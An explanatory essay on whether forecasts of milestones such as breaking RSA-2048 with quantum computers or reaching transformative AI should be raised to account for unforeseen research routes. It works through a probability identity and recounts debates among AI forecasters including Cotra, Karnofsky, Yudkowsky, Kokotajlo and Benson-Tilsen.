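# Whether unforeseen research routes should raise the forecast of a technological milestone

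## The question and its arithmetic

To predict when a technology will arrive, forecasters often follow one technical approach, measure how fast it is improving, and work out when it will be good enough. Such a forecast leaves out every other approach that could reach the same goal, including those nobody has thought of yet. How much a forecaster should add for them is disputed, and much of the recent argument concerns forecasts of advanced AI. The arithmetic is the same for any technology, but it is easier to follow in a field where the competing approaches already have names.

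Much of the internet's encryption relies on RSA-2048, which an attacker could break by finding the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. Ordinary computers cannot do this in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) assumed that quantum hardware would keep improving exponentially and estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. Such an extrapolation requires a record of past progress, and in 2020 most of that record came from superconducting circuits, the hardware that IBM and Google build. If a reader accepts the estimate for superconducting machines, how much should she add for trapped ions, neutral atoms held in place by lasers, and designs that no physicist has yet proposed?

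### Milestones and routes

A milestone is a capability that a forecaster defines by the result, whatever method produces it. Factoring RSA-2048 is an example. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines another, the "Automated Coder", as an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a project building advanced AI, without specifying how the system works inside. A route is a technical approach that could reach the milestone. The named route is the one whose progress the forecaster has estimated, and an unnamed route is any route left out of the estimate.

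Some routes that a forecast doesn't name are well known. A forecaster who looked only at superconducting circuits, for example, would have left out neutral atoms. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that about 102,000 atomic qubits (a qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit) could factor RSA-2048 in 97 days, and that 11,000 to 14,000 could do it much more slowly. Laboratories have trapped arrays of more than 6,000 atoms, but have run error-corrected computations on no more than about 500. The forecaster can estimate this route the way she estimated the first, but she can't do that for a route nobody has conceived, because it has no prototype to measure and no roadmap to discount.

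The forecaster partly chooses where one route ends and the next begins. In 2025 Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* put the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 at one million error-prone qubits running for a week, a twentieth of the number of qubits in the company's 2019 estimate. That reduction came from better methods on the same route, so it belongs in the estimate for the named route. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) is harder to classify. Cat qubits are also superconducting circuits, but their design suppresses one of the main kinds of error in the hardware itself, and the paper puts the requirement at 22,593 of them running for 3.14 days. A forecaster can count this result under the named route if she tracks superconducting machines in general, or under known alternatives if she tracks only the standard design, as long as she counts it only once.

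Raising a forecast means giving the milestone a higher probability by a given date, and so an earlier expected date. Unknowns can also lower a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, lowered his by moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he suspected limitations and mistakes in the model that he could not identify, as well as data shortages that it left out.

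### The identity

Let p(T) be the probability that the named route succeeds by date T. Let r(T) be the probability that some other route succeeds by T, given that the named route has not. Then P(T), the probability that any route at all reaches the milestone by T, is

P(T) = p(T) + (1 − p(T)) × r(T)

The named route succeeds by date T with probability p(T), in which case the milestone is reached whatever the other routes do. If it has not succeeded by then, which happens with probability 1 − p(T), at least one other route has succeeded with probability r(T). The two cases are mutually exclusive, so the probability of reaching the milestone by T is their sum, p(T) + (1 − p(T))r(T). The factor 1 − p(T) prevents double counting, because p(T) already includes the futures in which both the named route and another route succeed.

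The formula does not assume that the routes are independent. Because r is a probability given that the named route has failed, it already accounts for any connection between them. For example, if a shared obstacle caused the failure, the other routes may also be less likely to succeed. p(T) must be read as the chance that the named route would succeed by T whether or not a rival succeeded first. Otherwise, an early success elsewhere would lower p(T) by ending work on the named route.

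In an invented example, a forecaster gives the named route a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by year 10 and a 60% chance by year 30. If r is 10% at year 10, the all-route forecast is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%. The other routes add seven points rather than ten because they make a difference only in the 70% of futures where the named route has failed. By year 30 the named route has failed in only 40% of futures, so the same r would add four points. But the other routes have also had longer by then. If their chance builds up at a steady yearly rate, 10% after ten years becomes 27% after thirty, and the year-30 forecast rises from 60% to 71%.

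| r at the date in question | Forecast for year 10 (p = 30%) | Forecast for year 30 (p = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 2% | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 30% | 51% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% |

Since r cannot be negative, P is never smaller than p. A correct route-specific forecast is therefore a lower bound on the all-route forecast. All parties to the dispute can accept this, because it is only arithmetic. They disagree about the size of r. An r of 2% would be lost when most forecasts are rounded, while an r of 30% would make an unlikely ten-year milestone slightly more likely than not.

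The smaller p is, the more the answer depends on r. If superconducting machines have a 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 by some date, and all other routes together have a 5% chance given that they fail, the total is 9.75%, almost double. At the extreme, p is zero and the whole forecast is r. Some people who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) is near take this view of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. They argue that these models can never become AGI, so a new paradigm (a family of methods that share their basic design) is needed and the date must be remote. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander replies that a remote date doesn't follow even if the premise is true. This is consistent with the identity, since r can be large or small when p is zero, and a remote date therefore needs a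 separate argument that r is small.

The same formula also splits r between known alternatives and routes nobody has yet conceived. Let k be the chance that a known alternative succeeds, given that the named route has not, and let u be the chance that an unconceived route succeeds, given that neither the named route nor any known alternative has. Then r = k + (1 − k) × u. In the running example, if known alternatives account for 8%, a u of just over 2% brings r to 10%. A forecaster can therefore defend a sizeable r by citing known alternatives while saying almost nothing about unconceived routes.

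### From probabilities to dates

People usually quote forecasts as dates, and the effect can look larger in that form. Suppose the named route has a constant success rate of 3% a year, meaning that if it has not yet succeeded, its chance of succeeding in any short interval is 3% times the interval's length in years. The probability that it has not succeeded after T years is e^(−0.03T). The median date is when this probability falls to one half, at T = ln 2 / 0.03, or 23.1 years.

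Now let the other routes together have a rate of 1% a year, independent of the first. The probability that nothing has succeeded after T years is the product of the two separate probabilities of failure:

e^(−0.03T) × e^(−0.01T) = e^(−0.04T)

The rates add to 4% a year, so the median becomes ln 2 / 0.04, or 17.3 years, nearly six years sooner than at 3% alone. These rates are close to the running example. A rate of 3% a year gives a probability of 26% by year 10 and 59% by year 30, and 1% a year gives the other routes an r of 9.5% by year 10.

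The median wait is inversely proportional to the total rate, so the effect of an added rate depends on its size relative to the existing one. An extra rate one third as large as the named route's cuts the wait by a quarter. An extra 0.1% a year would bring the median only to 22.4 years, a change of about nine months that no forecaster could distinguish from noise. Assuming a constant rate also overstates the early chances of undiscovered routes, which can hardly be as likely to succeed next year as in year 20.

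### Estimates and bounds

Published forecasts of the same milestone often assume different routes to it. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) turns the hardware roadmaps of three companies into dates for breaking RSA-2048: 2034 for IBM's superconducting circuits, 2033 for IonQ's trapped ions, and 2028 for QuEra's neutral atoms. Each date covers only one route, so if all three roadmaps were reliable, the milestone would arrive by 2028, the earliest date. But the paper calls the roadmaps overly optimistic, QuEra's in particular. Taking the earliest date is the right rule only when the dates are sound, because otherwise it favors the company that exaggerates most.

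Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts how likely the milestone was, without specifying a technology. The answers came to 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. These forecasts cover all routes, so they already include r, but comparing them with a route-specific forecast may not isolate it. The identity rearranges to r = (P − p) / (1 − p). With a p of 5% before 2039, from Sevilla and Riedel, and a P of 51–70% by about 2040, from the survey, r comes out between 48% and 68%. Undiscovered routes may account for little of that, because the survey came five years after the extrapolation, in the same year as Google's twentyfold reduction, and the experts may have given superconducting machines better odds than the 2020 model implied.

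An estimate is a forecaster's best figure for a quantity, and a bound is a limit that the quantity should not pass. A bound on one route does not always apply to the milestone. A lower bound on p is also a lower bound on P, but an upper bound on p, such as "less than 5% before 2039", does not limit P unless r also has an upper bound. When forecasters give dates instead of probabilities, a latest plausible date for the milestone amounts to a lower bound on its probability by that date.

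The floor also holds only if the forecaster has p right, and the best-known AI forecast of this type shows how that condition can fail. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Those dates now look late, and Alexander writes in his later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the funder that produced the report, quotes Cotra in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as writing that the model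 covers "one particular path" out of many, and that if its analysis is correct its probabilities "should be underestimates".

This is the identity's lower bound, with the same condition. But the model estimated the probability that the computation would be affordable, and a project can have the computation and still lack the data or the testing it needs. The model's figure can therefore be higher than p, in which case it is not a lower bound. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in a near-term year like 2025 and understate it in a year like 2075, by which time people would probably have found an entirely different path. Overall, she treated the figures as a rough central estimate.

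In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky preferred to use the biological anchors report for statements like "it would be surprising if this had not happened by such a year". He put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50% and said he would struggle to understand anyone below 25% or above 75%. These bounds are judgements about which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, so they are weaker than the inequality between P and p, which holds regardless of anyone's judgement.

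### Three positions on the size of r

Burden of proof is the amount of evidence a claim needs to move a forecast from its starting probability. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. Most startups come nowhere near Google's success, so her claim starts with a very low probability and she has to show what makes her startup different.

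The first position is that the forecaster should raise a route-specific forecast, because any route could reach the milestone and she has counted only one. The second is that she should assign no probability to an unnamed route until there is evidence for it. This is close to Karnofsky's view of the near term: he grants that a completely different AI paradigm could emerge but sees no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. The third is that many forecasts are based on long-run performance trends that already reflect earlier unforeseen routes, so a forecaster who adds r counts such routes twice.

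## The case for raising the forecast

People who want to raise a route-specific forecast point out that only one route has to succeed for the milestone to be reached. Suppose that five routes each have a 10% chance of reaching it by a given date. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The milestone then has a 41% chance of arriving by that date, compared with the 10% that a forecaster would give after examining only one route.

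### Many paths to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His milestone was superintelligence, which he defined as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from a series of online notes on the book, lists the five routes he considered: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer model), biological enhancement of human cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people and organizations. A later instalment, *SRG 4*, reports his conclusion that we can be more confident of reaching superintelligence eventually because there are many possible paths to it.

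The word "eventually" matters here. In The Conversation the same year, Bostrom said he had no strong opinion about the date. A survey of AI researchers had given a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. He thought that estimate was not entirely crazy, but added that human-level machine intelligence could arrive much sooner or very much later. An argument for eventual arrival can include every route that works, while a forecast with a deadline can include only those fast enough to meet it. Genetic selection for intelligence, for example, might add a lot to the chance of superintelligence at some point, but the first people it produced would need about two decades to grow up, so it adds almost nothing to a 15-year forecast.

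It is also hard to say how many separate routes there are. Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, because of the health risks and because the brain probably has other bottlenecks. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that only digital minds had a realistic chance, so that there "aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". Another reader proposed that people working with better and better AI could form a superintelligent organization. Someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, which would make this part of the AI route. Experts also disagree about which routes to count. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation got 0% among the 100 most cited AI authors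 and 46% among people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence.

The routes can also help each other. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to contribute to biologically inspired AI before emulation itself succeeded, and he expected enhanced humans to make faster progress in computer science. Because of such links, the failure probabilities can't be multiplied as if the routes were independent. The total in the five-route example ranges from 10%, if all the routes succeed in exactly the same futures, to 50%, if no two ever succeed in the same future. So the asymmetry doesn't determine how much the other routes raise the forecast, which could be anything from nothing to a factor of five.

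### What forecasters leave out

A forecaster who thinks she has already counted the routes that matter may be wrong, because forecasters tend to model what they can measure. The biological anchors report is an example. Karnofsky, while defending it, conceded that it "acts as if" somebody will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on long, difficult tasks, which he thought unlikely. He expected narrow AI systems to take on broader and broader work as money, data and better designs accumulated, with no single decisive training run. But forecasters can extrapolate the price of computation from a long record, and they have no comparable record for better designs.

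When Ajeya Cotra answered questions about her report online, she explained that she spent most of her energy on specific objections to her model because they were more likely to help her decide which way to move the forecast, while a general worry about some future paradigm shift often does not. A reader called this "the lamppost issue", after the person who searches under the lamppost because that is where the light is. The reader replied that if unknown unknowns affect the probabilities, a forecaster should include them or at least acknowledge them openly, and granted that Cotra did acknowledge them. Psychologists have found in experiments that people similarly neglect unlisted possibilities.

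This is a good reason to think that forecasts are incomplete, but it is less clearly a reason to raise them, and the discussion that produced the lamppost objection also included a case for lowering them. Cotra pointed out that general caution pulls in two directions. Being very uncertain means spreading the probability more widely, which puts more of it on the next few years, but people who predict that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad track record. Another participant suggested that, together, these considerations should spread the forecast out with somewhat more weight on later dates, and Cotra called that fair.

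A forecaster can overlook obstacles as well as routes. Karnofsky noted that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make the huge training runs unnecessary, but a shortage of training data could also delay the named route. The lamppost objection is therefore a reason to raise the forecast only if p already allows for such obstacles.

### The incentive to find a faster route

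Other routes matter only if somebody finds them. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that researchers have a motive to look for them when the known route is slow. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imagined opponents, including a fictional version of Open Philanthropy, so the objections below are his own versions of what the other side would say.

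In his account, AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the computing power required. The amount available rises along a trend that anyone can graph. The amount required falls as researchers learn more about how to build AI, and nobody knows how to graph that decline. But its direction is predictable, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Researchers also speed the decline by looking for the route that takes the fewest resources and arrives earliest, and they are keener to find a shortcut than the forecaster is to imagine one. If the known route would take until 2050, they have three decades to find a better one.

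Yudkowsky concluded that if AGI came in 2040, it would come by a route that the forecasters of 2021 did not know how to take. If it came in 2025, it might well come by a route that some researchers already knew, but then a forecast centred on 2050 would have been wrong about that route. On this reasoning, a late date for the known route is an unreliable forecast of AGI, because the later the date, the more time there is for somebody to find another route first.

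Yudkowsky's example is an estimate from around 2006. Someone on the internet had calculated that evolution used about 10⁴³ computer operations' worth of animal brain activity to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was not coming any time soon. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure as absurdly high when he saw it. He thought re-running evolution would take so much computation that people would find a more efficient way to build a mind, though he did not know that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through a long series of small corrections, would become the standard method. On this view, a forecaster can predict that a better method will appear without being able to predict which. The field did change quickly. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a well-known machine learning competition, averaged the output of 107 separate models, because there was no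 standard way to improve results by using more computation on one model. Deep learning provided one within a few years.

The fictional Open Philanthropy replies that its model already allows for better methods, since it assumes that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that a new route uses computation in a different way, rather than doing the same thing a little faster. If steady halving were the only improvement, he says, then techniques from 2006 with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, should have been able to play Go at a professional level, which he clearly thinks they could not do.

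Another objection in the dialogue is stronger. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10 trillion operations per second. Someone applying the incentive argument in 1988 would have told Moravec that engineers would find a method that needed less computing power than the brain's, so AGI would arrive before 2010. The computers were ready in 2008, but nobody knew how to build AGI with them. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, but he answers that Moravec's estimate was irrelevant to when AGI would arrive, so the right response in 1988 was "I don't know".

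His opponents then ask how he can call their estimate both too unreliable to be an upper bound and predictably too late. He admits there is "some justice" in this and splits his claim in two. He says the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that he thinks its dates are too late because of his own view of the field. For anyone using the identity, this means that the prospect of a faster route, which belongs in r, cannot correct a bad estimate of p.

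Even with a sound p, the size of the adjustment depends on whether effort can buy discoveries. Take the earlier example of constant yearly success rates, and suppose that the named route looks slow, so researchers start trying alternatives:

| What happens when researchers look elsewhere | Named route | Other routes | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 3% a year | 1% a year | 17.3 years |
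| New researchers triple the rate on other routes | 3% | 3% | 11.6 years |
| The rate triples, but the named route loses people | 2% | 3% | 13.9 years |
| The named route loses people and the search finds nothing sooner | 2% | 1% | 23.1 years |

In the last row, the incentive delays the milestone. This could happen if the missing discovery depended on an instrument or a theory from another field, which hiring in this field would not produce. The case is pessimistic, since researchers who saw no results would presumably go back to their earlier work, but it shows that a motive to search does not necessarily raise the chance of finding something.

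Yudkowsky was certain that better paradigms than deep learning exist, but said that he knew far less about how fast real knowledge accumulates. He guessed that a more efficient paradigm would probably have appeared by 2040, and put three question marks after the date. The biological anchors dates now look late, as he expected. However, he also suspected that the existing type of language model would stall not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whereas *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with getting the scaling hypothesis right.

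### Kokotajlo and Karnofsky on 2036

In a post on 18 November 2021, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. He said every case he had heard for such an early date required a number of uncertain pieces to fall into place. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, replied in the comments the next day that the opposite was true. He was forecasting an "AI-induced point of no return", roughly the moment after which people can do little to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, and he expected transformative AI within five years of it. He said he would be mildly surprised if that point had not come by 2036.

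Kokotajlo argued that the milestone would fail to arrive only if several conditions all held. Every task that could bring it about would have to be "long-horizon", meaning that an AI must act for a long time before it learns whether it succeeded, which makes training expensive. AI systems would have to fall short of human level on all of those tasks, whether they generalized from easier tasks or split the work into smaller parts. No paradigm that learns from less data would have to appear. And AI would have to be unable to greatly speed up AI research, even with networks the size of a human brain that beat people at every short task for which there was data. He acknowledged that a single event, such as a world war or a breakdown in the scaling trends, could delay everything at once.

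Karnofsky replied the same day that there had also been many possible tasks and ways to reach them in 1970 and in 1990. He asked what was different now, if that hadn't been a reason to expect transformative AI within 15 years then. He expected Kokotajlo to point to the size of the latest models, and agreed that it was relevant. But he said that GPT-3 was within a factor of 1,000 of his threshold for brain size and had been out for more than a year, and seemingly nobody had got it to do an economically useful task in much the way a person would.

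Kokotajlo replied the following day that the routes had become concrete. He pointed to the language models, measured scaling laws, expert-level play in complex video games, and networks approaching the size of the brain that existed in 2021. Fifteen years earlier, he argued, the only method had been to hope for a huge, unprecedented breakthrough. He also thought one year was too little time to judge GPT-3. But he admitted that Karnofsky had a point, since somebody in 2006 could have similarly listed the advances made since 1991. He wrote that the real test would be to wipe his memory, send him back to 2006 and see whether he was just as optimistic.

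By then both men had stopped arguing from the number of routes. If a long list of possible routes existed in 1970, 1990 and 2021, no one can tell from the list alone which of those years is close to the milestone. Kokotajlo said the difference was evidence about particular routes. He also mentioned that his dates came from Cotra's model with different weights, not from reasoning about how many ways there were to succeed.

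When the discussion resumed in January 2022, Karnofsky listed observations that would bring his forecast to within 15 years. One was a successful training run in which the AI had to take 100,000 or more steps between rewards. Another was digital assistants that handled multi-step tasks about as reliably as a human assistant, on a trend towards doing the work of top scientists. He accepted that some paths had become more plausible, but thought that each was still quite unlikely to reach the milestone by 2036 and that they were "not independent either". He suggested that Kokotajlo put a probability on each.

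Kokotajlo did so, for a world in 2030 where computing, algorithms and spending had grown as fast as Cotra projected and the scaling laws still held:

| Way to reach a point of no return | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Some decisive task needs only short-horizon training | 65% |
| A network smaller than the brain manages with medium-horizon training | 20% |
| A brain-sized network generalizes from short tasks | 60% |
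| A group of AI systems splits up the task | 25% |
| New methods learn from much less data, including any paradigm shift | 33% |
| Developers scale up EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play | 20% |

He said that the numbers were off the cuff and that they added up to about 80%. If the six routes were independent, the total would be over 95%, and if the less likely ones worked only in futures where the most likely one did, it would be 65%. His 80% falls between the two, so he may have made some allowance for overlap. But even 65% is well above one half, so the dispute did not depend on how the routes combine. Karnofsky replied that the individual probabilities seemed too high. If each were a fifth as large, the total would be 13% with complete overlap and 37% with independence, so the forecast would change from likely to unlikely even though the number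 of routes stayed the same.

Kokotajlo's 80% for 2030 depended on all those trends continuing, and he said he also wanted to defer somewhat to people such as Karnofsky and Cotra. His actual forecast for the next five years was about 20%.

Karnofsky also questioned whether some of the entries were separate possibilities. One of Kokotajlo's decisive tasks was persuasion, in which AI tools made propaganda and censorship so effective that society could no longer respond sensibly to new problems. Karnofsky thought this would take such extreme powers of persuasion that it added little beyond the possibility of AI doing advanced research. In March 2022 he repeated his question about 1970 in a new form, writing that the same reasoning would have led people to expect a point of no return from earlier changes in communication, such as radio and television. Kokotajlo called this a good argument and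 ranked the internet and big data above AI language models as a likely cause of dramatic change, but he still thought the danger deserved more research. The exchange ended in April without agreement.

The 33% in Kokotajlo's table is the only entry that covers routes nobody had conceived. He got it by supposing that AI had gone through two paradigm shifts in 60 years, and he assumed that another one as large as deep learning would bring the point of no return very soon after. At a constant rate, two shifts in 60 years give a 23–26% chance of at least one in the eight or nine years that remained, so his figure was somewhat high even on his own assumption. He wrote that he had not realized how likely a shift was until he did the calculation, and he guessed that his dates should therefore be earlier. He also wished that someone would work out whether the recent growth in investment had made paradigm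 shifts more frequent, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

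## The case for requiring evidence of a route first

Kokotajlo assigned 33% to methods he could not describe, based mainly on how often AI research had changed course in the past. The second position is that a forecaster needs better evidence than that before she raises her forecast. Its defenders often say the burden of proof is on whoever expects an unnamed route to succeed. They use "burden of proof" in two senses, and a forecaster can derive a number from only one of them.

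### Two meanings of burden of proof

In one sense, the burden of proof is the amount of evidence a claim needs. This is easiest to measure in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. To reach 50%, a claim that starts at 1% needs evidence that multiplies its odds by 99, while a claim that starts at 20% needs a factor of only 4.

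In the other sense, the burden is a rule about which side has to argue. If that side fails to make its case, the other side's view stands. When Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim requiring strong evidence, one reader replied that the burden was still on people who expect it soon. Another reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them. The physicists would presumably put the burden on Toner, while AI engineers might put it on the physicists.

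A rule of this kind cannot settle the size of r. If the forecaster gives unnamed routes no probability until somebody produces evidence, she has set their share of r to zero, which means she is certain that none of them will succeed by the date in question. Evidence could never change that figure, because zero times any factor is still zero. The second position therefore makes sense only as the claim that unnamed routes start with a low probability and that nobody has yet produced much evidence to raise it.

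### Choosing a starting probability

In an August 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky discusses people who find no particular flaw in a forecast but think it too wild to believe. He suggests that they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes the forecast look very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google looks very unlikely to succeed when compared with other startups.

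The starting probability depends on which centuries this one is compared with. Karnofsky was defending a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. If civilization lasts billions of years, there will be tens of millions. Karnofsky preferred a narrower comparison, with the next 100 centuries. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization in that time, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens.

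The table shows how much evidence each comparison requires, using the lower end of his range. The last row is about a different claim, AGI by 2060. Its starting probability comes from a report whose estimate was based only on how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI without succeeding.

| Comparison | Starting probability | Karnofsky's probability | Factor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centuries, if civilization lasts billions of years | Under 1 in 10 million | 15% | Over 1.7 million |
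| All centuries, if the future is as long as the past | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 18,000 to 180 |
| The next 100 centuries | About 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 180 |
| The history of attempts to build AGI | 13% | 50% | 7 |

Even a single record, such as that of economic growth, can support opposite conclusions depending on the period considered. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and Karnofsky thought that AI able to automate science might push growth to 100% a year or more. No such jump occurred in those two centuries, which made him especially skeptical of dates up to 2036. Over all of human history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection from that longer record puts the arrival of explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

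He also considered the objection that people have always overhyped AI. A review of past forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that a second wave in the early 1980s was more about commercial expert systems than human-level AI. That makes one period of overconfident forecasts about human-level AI rather than a long series, and he saw little reason to impose a massive burden of proof because of it. He accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but thought that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds.

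He warned that some burdens of proof are too general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and if they dismissed every wild-sounding claim, they would conclude that they didn't. Similarly, a forecaster who always assigned no probability to unnamed routes would be wrong about every milestone reached through one.

An unnamed route's probability starts close to zero if the forecaster compares it with individual research ideas, most of which fail, but much higher if she compares the next 15 years with earlier 15-year periods in AI. The second comparison fits better because r depends on what the whole field finds, not on any one idea. On Kokotajlo's assumption of two paradigm shifts in 60 years, the chance of at least one in 15 years is 39%. But a paradigm shift might not lead to the milestone in time. If only one in five did, the chance of reaching the milestone this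 way would be about 10%.

### Karnofsky's discount

In his November 2021 post on the biological anchors report, Karnofsky wrote that he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered the figure to about 50% here because he thought there was a "significant though not overwhelming" burden of proof.

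That divides the odds by between 1.5 and 1.9, a very light burden compared with the factors of 180 and more in the table. He also applied it differently, by discounting his overall impression rather than starting from a low probability and asking whether the evidence was strong enough to raise it. This is reasonable if the impression came only from the evidence about AI. But if he was mildly rather than very surprised because the claim already seemed wild to him, the discount counts the same doubt twice.

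The discount is also large compared with many values of r. In the running example, an r of 10% raises the year-30 forecast from 60% to 64%. Taking off ten points for the burden of proof would then lower it to 54%, which is below the original forecast.

Karnofsky described his preference for somewhat later dates as erring on the conservative side. This surprised one reader, who wrote that the conservative assumption for anyone preparing for dangerous AI is that it will come early, since that leaves less time. The reader was talking about which mistake would be worse. That matters for deciding what to do, but it is not evidence about when AI will arrive.

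Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years, but was more open about later dates. One reason he gave for a 50% probability by 2060 was that researchers would have 40 years to find more efficient algorithms, "some of which could be big breakthroughs". He put the probability at two in three by 2100, when they would have had 80 years, longer than programmable digital computers had existed. He named none of these breakthroughs, so even he did not require evidence of a particular route when the deadline was far enough away.

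### Blockers and bridges

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risks of advanced AI, asks for a different kind of evidence. He thinks the first AGI will probably require several significant ideas about how intelligence works, comparable to gradient descent or the idea of probability, and that many of them have to come in sequence. In an earlier essay, he described an intuition he often heard in conversation, that researchers have now removed the blockers that kept today's systems from becoming AGI, so AGI could come at any time.

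He replied that this would follow only for someone who already had a design for AGI that lacked a single part, so that the design would be complete once somebody else made it. But the people he talked to had no such design and did not think they needed one. A bridge carries weight because engineers found a way to make it do so, and a structure won't necessarily stand just because nobody can see what would stop it from standing.

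Benson-Tilsen allowed that in some fields things tend to work unless something blocks them. He agreed with Kokotajlo that animal breeders get results with almost no understanding of what goes on inside the animal, but pointed out that they select from genomes that evolution has already refined. Similarly, an engineer designing a part much like her previous ones can expect a new idea to work because she can fill in the details from experience. Nobody has built an AGI, so researchers have no comparable working material to start from. Benson-Tilsen said he would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers could modify emulations of whole brains.

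Benson-Tilsen is equally wary of people who say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play worked very well for board games and can generate unlimited training data, but he thinks that the self-play of children, or of evolution, is far richer than a program's. This means that an alternative route can have a name, and even a successful demonstration, and still lack most of what it would need to reach the milestone.

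Some people answer that with so many researchers trying, somebody will work out whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen thought this was partly true, but said that people who use it to show that we already understand enough are making an accounting mistake, because they count understanding that somebody may acquire later as if we already had it.

An invented example shows what the mistake costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers already know enough, in which case a project has a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by the deadline. If they don't know enough, there is a 30% chance that somebody finds the missing idea in time to use it, and the project, which starts later, then has a 40% chance. The total is

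0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 16.8%

A forecaster who treats the missing idea as already known would say 60%, and one who gives future discoveries no credit would say 6%. Benson-Tilsen's objection rules out the 60% but doesn't support the 6%, because nearly two thirds of the correct total comes from an idea that nobody has had yet.

The researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated the question in 2025. Demski put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen thought it less than 4% likely that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then. He argued that a computer does not contain the necessary ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge by default, and that nobody had strong evidence that researchers had found all or most of those ideas. He therefore thought forecasters should spread their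 probability over many decades.

He also said what would change his mind. For a bridge, it would be enough to have built one already, or to show through engineering and mathematics that the design handles the main problem, bearing loads. The amount of evidence he wanted depended on the probability being claimed. At 15% he would still have disagreed with Demski, but he would have found the figure less strange. This makes sense because going from 4% to 15% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 4, while going from 4% to 60% takes evidence that multiplies them by 36.

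His own forecast relied heavily on unnamed routes. In the earlier essay, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years, and said the figure would have been lower if he had not allowed for his model being wrong. He gave another 40–45% to the 45 years or so after that, even though he thought the field still lacked some of the ideas it needed, so most of that probability must belong to methods nobody had yet worked out.

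### Some route or this route

Demski accepted the point about steel, but said that the odds of a bridge rise a lot when people are trying to build one. He also asked whether the same argument would have shown, before anyone had built a bridge, that bridges were a long way off. He added that researchers improving AI can keep trying after they fail, so they don't need to foresee every problem. Benson-Tilsen replied that researchers could keep fixing shortcomings and still not get a system capable of creative science. Repeated attempts help most when each failure shows what is missing, and the two disagreed about whether the failures of AI systems do that.

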